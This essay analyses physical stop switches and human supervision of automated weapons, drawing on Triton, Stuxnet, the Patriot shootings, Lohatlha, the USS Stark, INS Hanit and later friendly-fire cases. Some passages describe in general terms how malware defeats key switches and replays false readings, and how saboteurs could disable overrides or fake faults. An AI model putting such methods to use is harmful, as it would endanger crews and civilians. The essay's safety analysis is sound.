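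In 2017 attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and targeted its safety system. They reached the Triconex controllers, computers that shut the process down if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The security company FireEye investigated and named the malware Triton. Each controller has a key switch on the front. The "run" position is supposed to prevent changes to the controller's program, and the "program" position allows them. Somebody had left the key at "program", so the switch did not block the attackers.

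In the right position, the key would probably have kept the malware out. But it was not a full physical override, because it relied on the controller's own software to accept or refuse changes. Analysts found that once the malware was inside, it could let the attackers read and alter the controller's memory whatever the key's position, so turning the key back to "run" would have given false reassurance without stopping them.

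A different safeguard saved the plant from serious harm. The controllers had redundant processors that checked one another. In August 2017 a check failed while the attackers were at work, and the controllers shut the plant down. That was a good result for a chemical plant, but the same response would disarm a defensive weapon. A weapon designer who copied this safeguard would have to accept more false stops.

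The main lesson of Triton for weapons is that people leave switches in whatever position is convenient. A gun could have a similar key to block changes to its software. In the safe position, the key would cut off the signal the memory chips need to record anything, and an alarm could sound whenever the key was in the other position. The Aegis officer who turned the firing key back to red after each simulated shot had the right habit, but that habit would be harder to enforce with a maintenance key, because a technician may need to leave it at "program" for days.

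Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, shows how an attacker can keep operators from intervening at all. It damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. The plant's control system was not connected to the internet, but Stuxnet could spread on USB drives. The security company Symantec traced its early infections to five organisations in Iran, which were probably its route into the plant.

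The malware recorded readings from normal operation and replayed them while it changed how the centrifuges ran. The operators saw normal readings, so they had no reason to use a stop button, even one that worked perfectly. According to the control systems expert Ralph Langner, one version also fed the recording to the plant's control program, so automatic protections that relied on those readings would not have been triggered.

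The damage at Natanz built up over months inside sealed machines, whereas a crew can hear a gun firing. So false displays would be more useful to an attacker who wanted the weapon to do something that looked normal, such as firing at a friendly aircraft that appeared on every screen as a missile. They would also help an attacker who wanted the weapon to miss.

### Physical access also helps saboteurs

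Scharre and Horowitz treated the crew's physical access as a safeguard, but anyone else who gets that access can misuse it. One of the weapons in GAO's review kept out remote attackers satisfactorily but failed against insiders and near-siders. DOT&E sends "close access teams" to test the physical security of military sites, and they carried out nine missions in the 2025 fiscal year. At several sites, the teams found weaknesses that would have let an intruder attack the computers. Physical security is therefore part of a weapon's cyber defence, even if the weapon has no network connection.

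A saboteur can also target the override itself. The simplest way is to turn the key off just before an enemy attack, though the crew might notice that. Tampering that leaves the switch in place but stops it from breaking the circuit is harder to detect. Everyday use may not reveal the problem, because firing a missile with the key on only proves that the circuit closes. To prove that it opens, somebody has to turn the key off and measure the voltage at the launcher. A sabotaged switch can go unnoticed until the next such test, which is at most a day away if the crew tests daily but may be months away if it tests once a year.

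The risk of misuse also grows with the number of people who can reach the switch. Suppose each of them has a one-in-10,000 chance of misusing it in a given year. If all 300 people on a ship can reach it, the chance that somebody misuses it is about 3 percent a year, compared with 0.1 percent if only ten can. But restricting access leaves fewer people able to stop the weapon in an emergency. A navy could reduce this problem by letting many people stop the weapon and only a few re-arm it, as long as the switch triggers an alarm so that nobody can disarm the ship unnoticed.

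Sabotage by hand is harder to carry out at scale than a software attack, because a saboteur has to visit each switch, while a single malicious update can reach every weapon of one type. An enemy would need people on 60 ships to disable the overrides on all of them. Physical overrides therefore still offer good protection against a mass failure, even if an insider can easily defeat any one of them. The exception is when a supplier builds the same flaw into every switch.

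### Making a healthy weapon look faulty

An attacker who can't make a weapon fire may be able to frighten its crew into disabling it. This could be much easier than taking control, because an attacker who wants a gun to shoot a chosen aircraft has to understand how it selects targets. Putting a strange message on a screen or restarting a console may be enough to make the gun look compromised, and American testers did both. The crew would then turn the key, leaving the ship without the gun's protection. The enemy would benefit only if missiles arrived before the crew restored the weapon, so the deception would need careful timing.

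Crews can also make the opposite mistake, like the operators who took a tester's reboot for an ordinary crash. Training them to react to every oddity would not solve the problem. Suppose a weapon behaves alarmingly 20 times a year because of ordinary faults, and once in ten years because somebody has made it dangerous. A crew that disabled it every time would be wrong 200 times for each time it was right. The Army's new launcher and its operations centre had frequent communications faults during the 2024 trial, so 20 alarming faults a year may not be far-fetched.

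A second source of information that the suspect computer doesn't control helps against both mistakes, but it can also fail in a well-planned attack. In Ukraine, attackers flooded a power company's call centre with calls so that customers could not report the blackout.

It also helps if the first response is easy to undo, which is another reason to cut only the firing voltage while the crew looks for evidence of an attack. If the crew shuts down the whole weapon, they may have to wait for its computers to restart, which is what a deceptive attacker would want.

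The order of these steps depends on whether the weapon is firing. If it is behaving oddly but not firing, the crew can check first. If it is already firing at something that may be friendly, checking first uses up ammunition and may get people killed, because a gun like Goalkeeper fires 350 rounds in five seconds.

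## How quickly a crew can stop a failing weapon

A malfunctioning weapon keeps doing harm until someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition. In his 2016 report, Scharre calls the harm it could do before people correct the failure its "damage potential". This potential depends on the weapon's destructiveness, rate of attack, ammunition supply and range, and on how long people take to step in. Supervision reduces only this last factor. Scharre compares a supervisor who is too slow to an inattentive person in a self-driving car in dense, fast traffic, who can grab the steering wheel but has only "the illusion of control".

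### Rounds fired before the crew acts

A rough estimate for a gun needs only its rate of fire, its ammunition and the crew's delay:

rounds wrongly fired = the smaller of (rounds in the magazine) and (rate of fire × delay)

The delay in stopping a failing gun is the time the crew needs to notice the failure, decide to act and operate the control, plus the time the gun takes to halt.

Recent versions of Phalanx fire 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, from a magazine of 1,550 rounds, according to commonly published figures. During a two-second delay, the gun fires 150 rounds. Continuous fire empties the magazine in about 21 seconds, after which stopping the gun saves no ammunition. The times below are invented, but they show how quickly small delays add up.

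| Who stops the gun | Notice | Decide | Act | Halt | Total delay | Rounds fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator watching the gun, with a hand on the switch | 1 s | 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 0.2 s | 2 s | 150 |
| Operator who tries a dead software button, then turns a key | 1 s | 0.5 s | 4.3 s | 0.2 s | 6 s | 450 |
| Operator who first asks an officer for permission | 3 s | 6 s | 0.8 s | 0.2 s | 10 s | 750 |
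| Sailor who runs to a breaker in another compartment | 3 s | 2 s | 30 s | 1 s | 36 s | 1,550 (all) |

If an attacker has disabled the software button, the key prevents the gun from firing 1,100 more rounds, because nothing else would have stopped it. The gun still fires 300 rounds during the four seconds the operator loses trying the button. In the 2023 ship accident, the crew kept using the familiar control for about a minute before they tried the override, which is enough time for a Phalanx to empty its magazine almost three times.

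The breaker is also a physical override, but it is too far away to help if the gun fires continuously. It becomes useful if the gun fires in bursts, and the pauses help the sailor more than running a few seconds faster would. For example, if the gun fires for two seconds and then pauses for three to check the result, the magazine lasts about 51 seconds, and the sailor reaches the breaker with 425 rounds left.

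Whether the crew notices a failure usually matters more than how quickly it reacts. If the crew recognises half of all failures and stops the gun within two seconds, the gun fires an average of 850 rounds per failure, because it empties its magazine in the other half. Cutting the delay to one second would lower that average by only about 38 rounds, while recognising 60 percent of failures would lower it by 140.

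Crews have more time to stop a missile battery, which launches at intervals of seconds or minutes. With a delay of 12 seconds after the first wrong launch, a battery that launches every five seconds fires three missiles in total, and one that launches every minute fires one. A Phalanx would fire 900 rounds in the same time. But one missile is usually enough to destroy an aircraft, and stopping the battery after the first wrong launch prevents only later ones.

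For guns too, the number of rounds fired is a poor measure of harm, because a short burst in the wrong direction can do far more harm than a thousand shells fired at an empty sky.

### The Lohatlha accident

On October 12, 2007, an anti-aircraft gun swung round during a South African army exercise at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape, and fired along the line of guns beside it, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15. The gun was a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon, which can fire under computer control or by hand.

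Early reports made it seem that a computer had run out of control. Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) repeated a newspaper account of a "wildly swinging, computerised" gun that sprayed hundreds of shells around the firing position. An officer reportedly risked her life trying to stop it but failed, and the gun emptied its "twin 250-round" magazine, which would be 500 rounds if each barrel had 250.

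Four days after the accident, the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament a very different account, reported in Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). He said eight guns stood 20 metres apart in a line facing north, each with a crew of four, firing at ground targets up to 2 kilometres away. The gun at the eastern end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, which Lekota described as a normal drill. The repaired gun then swung all the way to the left, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second. The shots hit the neighbouring gun and killed or injured people at every gun beyond it.

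In January 2008, *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gave a third version, in which the gun turned 90 degrees and fired eight shells in two seconds. Readers can check each account against the usual published rate of fire for this type of gun, which is about 550 rounds a minute from each barrel.

| Account | Rounds | Stated duration | Rate this implies | Time needed at the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
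| Early press report | 500, from two barrels | Not given | – | 27 s |
| Minister in parliament | 15–20, from one barrel | 0.125 s | 7,200–9,600 a minute | 1.6–2.2 s |
| Engelbrecht | 8 | 2 s | 240 a minute | 0.9 s, if from one barrel |

The minister's figures cannot both be right, because they imply that the barrel fired 13 to 17 times faster than its published rate. At the published rate, it would have fired about one round in an eighth of a second. His count of shots fits Engelbrecht's duration, since one barrel fires about 18 rounds in two seconds. The burst most plausibly lasted about that long, although no official account gives both that shot count and that duration.

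Whether anyone could have helped depends on how long the gun fired. If it fired for 27 seconds, an officer who reached a working stop switch after five seconds would have prevented about 400 of the 500 shots. If it fired for two seconds, the burst was over about as soon as an alert operator with a hand on the switch could have ended it, so the officer who tried to intervene would have had no chance.

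A board of inquiry under a retired general, Johan Jooste, found a mechanical cause. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that a part had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and a lever on its hand and motor drive. Engelbrecht added that the police, like the board, had ruled out a software fault. The reports of these findings don't explain why the gun was firing as it swung.

The accident is therefore a poor example of runaway software, and it complicates the case for relying on hardware. Lekota told parliament that all eight guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel in position. In electric mode, a computer keeps the barrel within preset boundaries. The crews at Lohatlha were relying on mechanical parts to hold the guns still, and a mechanical part failed.

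The inspectors also found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A similar pin had failed in another country, and Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa about it. So hardware can share a flaw across a fleet, as software can. But wear had broken the pins in only about a fifth of the guns, while a faulty program would have been in all of them. The army took the guns out of service, and the board recommended a redesign.

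Richard Young, the head of a South African defence technology company, thought a simpler device would have prevented the deaths. He told Engelbrecht that the gun appeared to lack end-stops, which keep a gun from turning beyond a chosen arc. Young said they would have blocked the swing and disconnected the mount's electrical and hydraulic systems. He was relying on the information then available, and the board did not find negligence. But his suggestion suits an accident that happened so quickly, because an end-stop acts as soon as the gun reaches it, without anyone having to notice the fault or decide to act.

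### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Missile battery crews have more time, but two American Patriot batteries still shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Extra seconds alone would not have corrected the batteries' mistakes.

In late March a Patriot battery detected a British Tornado, and the battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The identification system that should have marked the Tornado as friendly didn't work. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later wrote that the system "performed very poorly" and that the same weakness had shown up in many training exercises. The battery needed a person's approval to fire, but the operator accepted the computer's classification and approved the launch. The missile killed the Tornado's crew of two.

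Scharre says three separate safeguards failed here: the classification, the identification system and the human in the loop. A physical override would have been a fourth, but the same people who had just approved the shot would have controlled it. They believed a missile was coming at them, so they had no reason to stop their own weapon.

A day later, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, without killing anyone. In Scharre's account, this is the only time anyone physically disabled a Patriot to stop it from shooting at friendly aircraft.

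Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by ordering the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. They apparently wanted a "second look" before launching any missile (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). The batteries could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready.

On April 2, a little over a week after the Tornado was shot down, a false missile track led to the loss of Lieutenant White's F/A-18. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post one level above the batteries, had ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either didn't know or forgot under pressure that the launchers would then fire by themselves.

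An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director because he had not terminated the engagement after the launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair. He thinks the board used hindsight when it judged that the officer had enough evidence to call off the attack, and he doubts the launch crew knew they had fired on an F/A-18. A physical override could not have helped by then, because the missiles had already left. Before the order, leaving the launchers on standby would have been enough to prevent the launch.

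The Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission for each engagement. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to ask permission to engage a ballistic missile. The batteries launched nothing more during the invasion, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

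Scharre credits operators with keeping these accidents from becoming far worse, writing that they were "able to regain control of the weapon system quickly" and halt it. He gives no source and doesn't describe anyone cutting power or turning a key. Hawley, in a more detailed account, describes only orders, changes of mode and withdrawn permissions. Neither writer describes a battery that kept firing after the initial error, so there may have been no runaway weapon to halt.

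People could still have prevented further shootings by slower means. Scharre argues that a Patriot with nobody to restrain it could have repeated the Tornado error whenever the same conditions came up, and the F-16 incident a day later makes this believable. But the first restriction that commanders imposed did not prevent the second shooting. They had plenty of time, with over a week between the two shootings, but chose a measure that one misunderstood order could undo. The record supports keeping people in charge of a weapon that makes rare mistakes, though it is not evidence that hardware overrides worked.

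The Patriots' record looks worse as a share of engagements than as a share of coalition flights. The two friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of the system's 11 engagements, a share that Army investigators called unacceptable. With so few engagements, that result is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. A pilot might find that fairly reassuring, but the share of engagements is more relevant to a crew deciding whether to trust a Patriot that is about to fire.

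### Vigilance and misplaced trust

The hardest figure to supply for the damage model is how long a crew takes to notice a failure. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, argues that people are very bad at watching an automated system and stepping in when it goes wrong. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, whose command trained Patriot crews, asked the Army's researchers how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that nobody can reliably do this. He thinks sustained vigilance is hard, stressful mental work that is unrealistic to expect from people who see nothing unusual for long periods.

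When a machine does the routine work, its operators get out of practice. They lose track of what it is doing and take longer to detect problems and longer to respond. Over months, they may also lose their skills. Simulators are of limited help, according to Hawley, because it is difficult to train people for the extreme situations in which they would need to intervene.

Even an alert crew may diagnose a fault correctly and then do the wrong thing. Scharre describes the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice disabled the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots took 11 seconds to identify the missing speed readings. Although the aircraft was flying normally, they then made a series of errors that put it into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. A Phalanx gun fires 825 rounds in 11 seconds. The pilots also had the autopilot's disconnection as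 a warning, while a gun with a design error may give its crew none.

Misplaced trust in a weapon's software can keep a crew from using an override that works. Hawley traces the Army's trust in Patriot to the 1991 Gulf War, when crews first used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no shootings, and the Army came out of the war confident in the system. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. In its investigation of the 2003 shootings, the Army criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

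Patriot's design made this trust more dangerous. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks, where it is much more likely to misidentify something. In automatic mode, its operators had few ways to influence a decision short of stopping it. Hawley had warned about such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. A technical specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

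Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He adds that the official requirement for "positive human control" can amount to little more than having someone sit at the console. If he is right, stationing a crew within reach of the switch does little to guarantee that they can stop a failing weapon.

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who compiled the 2021 catalogue of air defence systems, reached a similar conclusion in *Meaning-less Human Control*, published the same year. They argue that decades of added automation have reduced the operators of many air defence weapons to a minimal role in individual decisions to fire. They say that because armed forces have come to accept this, it now sets a low standard for human control over other weapons. In their view, operators have more than nominal control only if they understand how the system selects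 targets, know enough about the situation, and can question the system's choice in the time available. Air defence crews often do not meet all three conditions.

One objection to Bode and Watts is that they rely heavily on disasters, such as the Patriot shootings and the Vincennes. These cases show how supervision fails but not how often it works, because inquiries seldom cover crews that reject a false target. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that crews usually have real control. Nobody outside the armed forces has the figures to settle that question.

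Scharre would answer that a supervisor who can't pass these tests for every shot can still limit the damage after a failure. A crew that can't question a decision made in four seconds may still notice that the weapon has just hit the wrong thing and turn a key to stop it. This is the strongest argument for giving a physical override to a crew with only nominal control over each shot, but it works better for a missile battery than for a gun that can empty its magazine in 21 seconds.

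Hawley's own recommendations assume that armed forces can improve supervision. He wants crews to learn through experience when they can trust the system, and to practise on difficult cases rather than rote drills. He cites nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks as places where organisations have stayed wary for long periods. Crews can also trust a weapon too little. He warns that during a mass missile attack, operators who supervise too closely may not let the automation do what the defence requires.

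After 2003, the Army added checks on decisions to fire and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, that crews moved on before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. His evidence is partly one insider's experience, and he had criticized the Army's choices long before the accidents. Still, he warned of such events in his 1992 paper, before they happened, so his warnings are hard to dismiss as hindsight.

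### Friendly fire since 2024

In December 2024 the crew of the USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake with less automation, as the captain himself decided to fire on the two American jets. TWZ reports that the missiles left the ship about a minute apart, so a stop within that minute could have prevented the second launch. The strike group's watch officer acted after almost five minutes, long enough that a ship firing once a minute could have launched several more missiles. *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but had not fired at it.

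If the Gettysburg had a key like the one on other Aegis ships, turning it to red after the first launch would presumably have blocked the second. A spoken order could have done the same, since no one has suggested that the ship's weapons failed to respond to commands. But no one on the ship both recognised the mistake and could act on it. The strike group's staff first saw a sign of trouble when its lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had taken for a missile. The investigators also criticised a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, which suggests that the captain's subordinates did not challenge him strongly enough.

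The crew had little chance to become familiar with the aircraft they were protecting. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shooting with the strike group, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). A shortage of refuelling ships had earlier cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. Many people in the combat information centre did not know when the jets were due back.

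A Navy officer told TWZ that the software problem affecting identification existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting, yet only the Gettysburg is known to have shot down a friendly jet. This gives some support to Scharre's view that differences between people protect a force against flaws that its machines share, but other ships may not have met the same combination of a new watch, reduced radar coverage and returning aircraft. The Navy says it has since spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

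The worst case of 2026 may have involved a fighter jet rather than a ground-based weapon. On March 2, the third day of the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. US Central Command first attributed this to "Kuwaiti air defenses", but people familiar with the incident later said that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a single jet may have fired all three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. Central Command declined to comment on that explanation.

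If a fighter pilot fired the missiles, a stop switch would have been irrelevant, because the pilot could have stopped by not firing again. The case would also weaken the idea that a person keeps a mistake from being repeated, since the same person would have made it three times. If a ground battery fired them, one question would be whether its crew could have learned of the first hit before the next launch.

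On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reported that Iran had been launching drones and missiles at ships and American forces in the area, and that a full investigation was under way. An override could have helped only if the weapon had fired, or kept firing, against its operator's wishes, and Central Command has not suggested that it did.

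## The cost of making a defence easy to switch off

A crew that doubts its weapon can err by leaving a faulty weapon running or by making a false stop, which means disabling a working weapon and exposing whatever it defends. Most measures that make the first mistake rarer, such as letting more people press the stop button or requiring less evidence before they do, make false stops more common.

### When a crew should stop its weapon

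Let p be the chance that the weapon is faulty, M the expected loss from letting a faulty weapon run, and A the expected loss from going undefended. If the crew leaves the weapon on, it loses M when the weapon is faulty, so the expected loss is pM. If the crew turns the weapon off, it loses A when the weapon was sound, so the expected loss is (1 − p)A. The crew should stop the weapon when pM is greater than (1 − p)A, which is the same as

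p > A/(A + M).

Suppose we count losses in lives and set M at 2, the number of people who died in the British Tornado in 2003. If missiles are on their way and going undefended would lead to ten deaths on average, A is 10, and the crew should keep the weapon running unless it is more than 10/12, or 83 percent, sure that something is wrong. On a quiet night A might be 0.1, and the threshold falls to about 5 percent.

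This rule assumes that a faulty weapon gives no protection. A gun that swings about at random may give none, but a weapon with a design error can misjudge one kind of aircraft and still shoot down most of the missiles. The expected loss from stopping it is then A whether or not it is faulty, so the crew should stop it only if pM is greater than A. With the battle figures, pM can never exceed A, because even a certain loss of two lives is smaller than an expected loss of ten. Few crews would reason this way about a friendly aircraft they could see, but the calculation may help explain why commanders in 2003 first tried to restrict the Patriots without taking them out of action.

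Nobody can work out p during an attack, but a commander can decide beforehand how much evidence a stop requires, and change the requirement as the danger changes. In harbour, any unexplained movement of the gun might be enough. Under attack, the order might be to stop only a weapon that is plainly firing at friendly forces, partly because an enemy may be faking a fault to get the weapon stopped.

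Most odd behaviour falls far short of either threshold. The earlier example of a weapon with frequent faults had 200 harmless alarms for every dangerous one, so the chance that any one alarm is dangerous is about 0.5 percent.

### One switch, two or three

Designers face the same choice when they wire the stop switches. As with the two contacts in a firing circuit, adding a second switch makes either failed stops or accidental stops rarer, depending on the wiring, and makes the other more common. Let q be the small chance that a switch fails when the crew needs it, and s the small chance that it trips by accident during an attack. If either of two switches can stop the weapon, the chance of a failed stop is q² and the chance of an accidental stop is about 2s. If both switches are needed to stop it, the chances are about 2q and s².

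Protection systems in nuclear reactors and chemical plants often use three channels and act when any two agree. The table compares all these arrangements with q and s both at 1 percent. The last column uses the battle figures, A = 10 and M = 2, and assumes the weapon becomes dangerous in one attack in 100.

| Arrangement | Stop fails | False stop | Expected deaths in 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
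| One switch | 1% | 1% | 100 |
| Two, either of which stops the weapon | 0.01% | 2% | 199 |
| Two, both needed | 2% | 0.01% | 1.4 |
| Three, any two needed | 0.03% | 0.03% | 3 |

False stops cause nearly all the deaths in the first two rows, because the ship needs its weapon in every attack but needs to stop it in only one in 100. No navy would accept a switch that tripped so often. Still, a single switch would have to trip in fewer than one attack in 50,000 before failed stops caused more deaths than false ones. In quiet conditions, with A at 0.1, the arrangement with three switches does best.

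Requiring two switches can delay the shutdown, a drawback the table leaves out. If the switches are at different stations and the second person takes three seconds to agree, a runaway Phalanx fires another 225 rounds. One operator could instead work both contacts with a single handle, which would still protect against a stray wiring fault but not against a mistaken operator.

American nuclear weapons have to meet a stricter version of both demands, which their designers call "always" and "never". The weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and it must never detonate otherwise. To meet the second demand, engineers isolate the detonators behind barriers that open only for a unique signal. They also build in parts that fail early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the barriers melt. The country can accept the risk of a dud because it has many warheads, and because an accidental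 detonation would do far more harm. A warship has less room for such caution, since it may have only one gun that can reach a particular missile, and only seconds to use it.

### USS Stark and INS Hanit

Military inquiries have examined two cases in which missiles hit a ship while an automatic defence was off or on standby. On the evening of May 17, 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The ship never fired a shot. The missiles killed 37 sailors and wounded 21, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed*.

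In the Los Angeles Times article *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, said he normally kept its Phalanx gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying friendly aircraft. He said the crew was switching it to automatic when the first missile hit. The U.S. Navy's formal investigation found that the gun was in standby, a less ready state than manual, for the whole attack. Its operator had gone to the toilet almost 20 minutes earlier without telling the officer in charge. In a later U.S. Naval Institute timeline, the crew put the gun into standby only a minute before the first hit.

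The crew had some time to prepare, because the ship detected the fighter about 11 minutes before the first hit. The fighter turned towards the ship about four minutes before the hit, but nobody in the combat information centre noticed until two minutes later, when the pilot was launching his first missile.

Brindel's preference for manual mode was defensible for most of the patrol. Briefers had told the crew that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely, though they had also warned of indiscriminate attacks. In the stopping rule, A was small until the fighter turned, then rose sharply within minutes. The crew needed to change the gun's setting just as quickly, and that depended on somebody noticing the turn.

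Automatic mode alone might not have saved the ship. The missiles came from ahead and to the left, and the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports that the crew never turned the ship so that the Phalanx could fire. The Navy's investigators judged that the ship's combat system could have defended it "if properly employed", a phrase quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

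The gun also had a badly connected wire that sometimes made it fail one of its tests. Brindel had not formally reported the fault, partly because an officer had told him that the gun worked in "battle short", a setting that keeps equipment running by overriding some of its protective cutoffs. Navies therefore already have controls that put availability ahead of safety for when a shutdown would be more dangerous.

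On July 14, 2006, during Israel's war with Hezbollah, a C-802 missile launched from the Lebanese shore hit the Israeli warship INS Hanit and killed four sailors. The ship carried Barak missiles, which are designed to intercept such weapons. Greenberg reported in *Inquiry* that the navy first said it had left the automatic interception system off because many Israeli aircraft were flying in the area. Brindel had given much the same reason 19 years earlier.

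A committee under Brigadier General Nir Maor later found that the decision had been more haphazard. According to The Jerusalem Post, an officer had deactivated Barak an hour before the strike without telling the captain. Ynet's *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat* adds that the crew had kept from the captain a fault in one of the ship's main radars. A 2006 U.S. Naval Institute article, written before the committee finished its work, had attributed the decision to the captain.

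The officer's action fitted what the navy believed at the time. Globes reported that, according to an early investigation, the navy's missile ships were in standby because nobody had defined an anti-ship missile as a threat. Military intelligence said that in 2003 it had passed on information about such missiles. When an officer raised the possibility on the morning of the attack, his superiors on the ship dismissed it as "imaginary and groundless".

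The head of the Israeli navy, David Ben Bashat, argued that the missile would have hit the Hanit even with every system working, because two other ships had detected it and mistaken it for an Israeli jet. His argument is persuasive if the Hanit's crew would have had to approve the shot, since they could easily have made the same mistake, but less so if the defensive system had been in automatic mode and needed no approval. However, a system that fired at that track might also have fired at an Israeli jet, which was why it had been left off.

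Both navies punished officers. Brindel and his weapons officer received reprimands and left the service. Katz, in *Halutz wont oust Navy officers*, reports that the Israeli officer who had switched off Barak lost his post and is barred from serving on naval ships. In 2003, by contrast, an Army board recommended a reprimand for an officer who had not stopped a Patriot engagement. Crews may fear whichever mistake their superiors punished last, even if the other mistake would kill more people.

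Two cases cannot show how often a switched-off defence leads to disaster, because inquiries are held after a ship is hit. Nobody counts the aircraft that flew past a warship safely only because its gun was in manual mode, though there have probably been some.

### When the gun is the last defence

On January 30, 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. CENTCOM (2024), the American military command for the region, reported no injuries or damage. A senior defence official confirmed in Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) that the ship had used its Phalanx. American destroyers had previously intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more, according to officials quoted in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*.

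A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers a nautical mile in about six seconds. If the Gravely's gun had been in standby, as the Stark's was, the crew would almost certainly not have had time to ready it once the missile was that close. Officials have not disclosed which mode the gun was in, or why the ship's longer-range weapons did not destroy the missile first. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, suggested to Navy Times that the missile may have flown too low for the ship to detect it until late.

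The value of a last defence depends on how many missiles get past the others, which gives a way to estimate A. Suppose four missiles attack a ship, one in ten gets past its longer-range weapons, the gun would stop 70 percent of those that do, and each hit kills ten people. (The three missiles that struck the Stark and the Hanit killed 41 people, or about 14 each.) Switching off the gun then results in 4 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 10 = 2.8 more deaths on average. With M at 2, the threshold for stopping it is 58 percent. If the longer-range weapons are out of action and all four missiles reach the gun, A rises to 28 and the threshold to 93 percent. A crew therefore needs to know whether the ship's other defences are working, because it can be quicker to stop the gun when they are.

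### The danger to crews

Stationing people beside a weapon puts them in danger even if they never touch the switch, because enemies tend to attack air defences early.

In June 2025, almost everyone left Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar because the United States expected an Iranian missile attack. About 44 American soldiers stayed to run two Patriot batteries. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that they expected to have about two minutes to deal with the attack (Altman, 2025, *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History*). Altman points out that the batteries would have been at the top of Iran's target list, though no one was hurt.

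Caine also mentioned a control that public accounts of Patriot seldom describe. Before the attack, a crew of five outside the vehicles "turns a key" and hands control of the missiles to a lieutenant inside. He did not explain the wiring, but the key sounds like an enabling switch at or near the launchers, and turning it back may well work as a physical override. Anyone who tried that during the battle would have been outdoors, under what Caine called "a lot of metal flying around".

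The war with Iran in 2026 has been far more dangerous for air defenders. An Associated Press investigation, carried in Ynet's *First the radars, then the rest* (2026), used satellite images to document more than 115 strikes on 26 sites. Patriot equipment in Bahrain and Kuwait was among the targets, according to a review of images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). US Central Command has not confirmed a claim, reported by The Intercept (2026), that Iran hit six Patriot radars in two weeks of July.

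Three American soldiers from air defence units died over one weekend that month (ABC News, *Who were the 3 US soldiers killed in Iranian attacks*, 2026). Private First Class Isabella Gonzales, a missile defence crew member, and First Lieutenant Tyler Feehan died after an attack on Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan. Sergeant Michael Swinton, an early warning operator, died in Iraq during the controlled detonation of a drone that had come down. By then the war had killed at least 17 American service members.

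These deaths do not show that standing near a launcher is more dangerous than being elsewhere on a base. ABC News does not say where on the base Gonzales and Feehan were, and Swinton's death did not involve a launcher. Iran also struck living quarters. William Goodhind, an investigator who reviewed the images for the Inquirer's article, concluded that it targeted them deliberately to cause mass casualties. A crew that left its launchers for a barracks on the same base might gain little safety.

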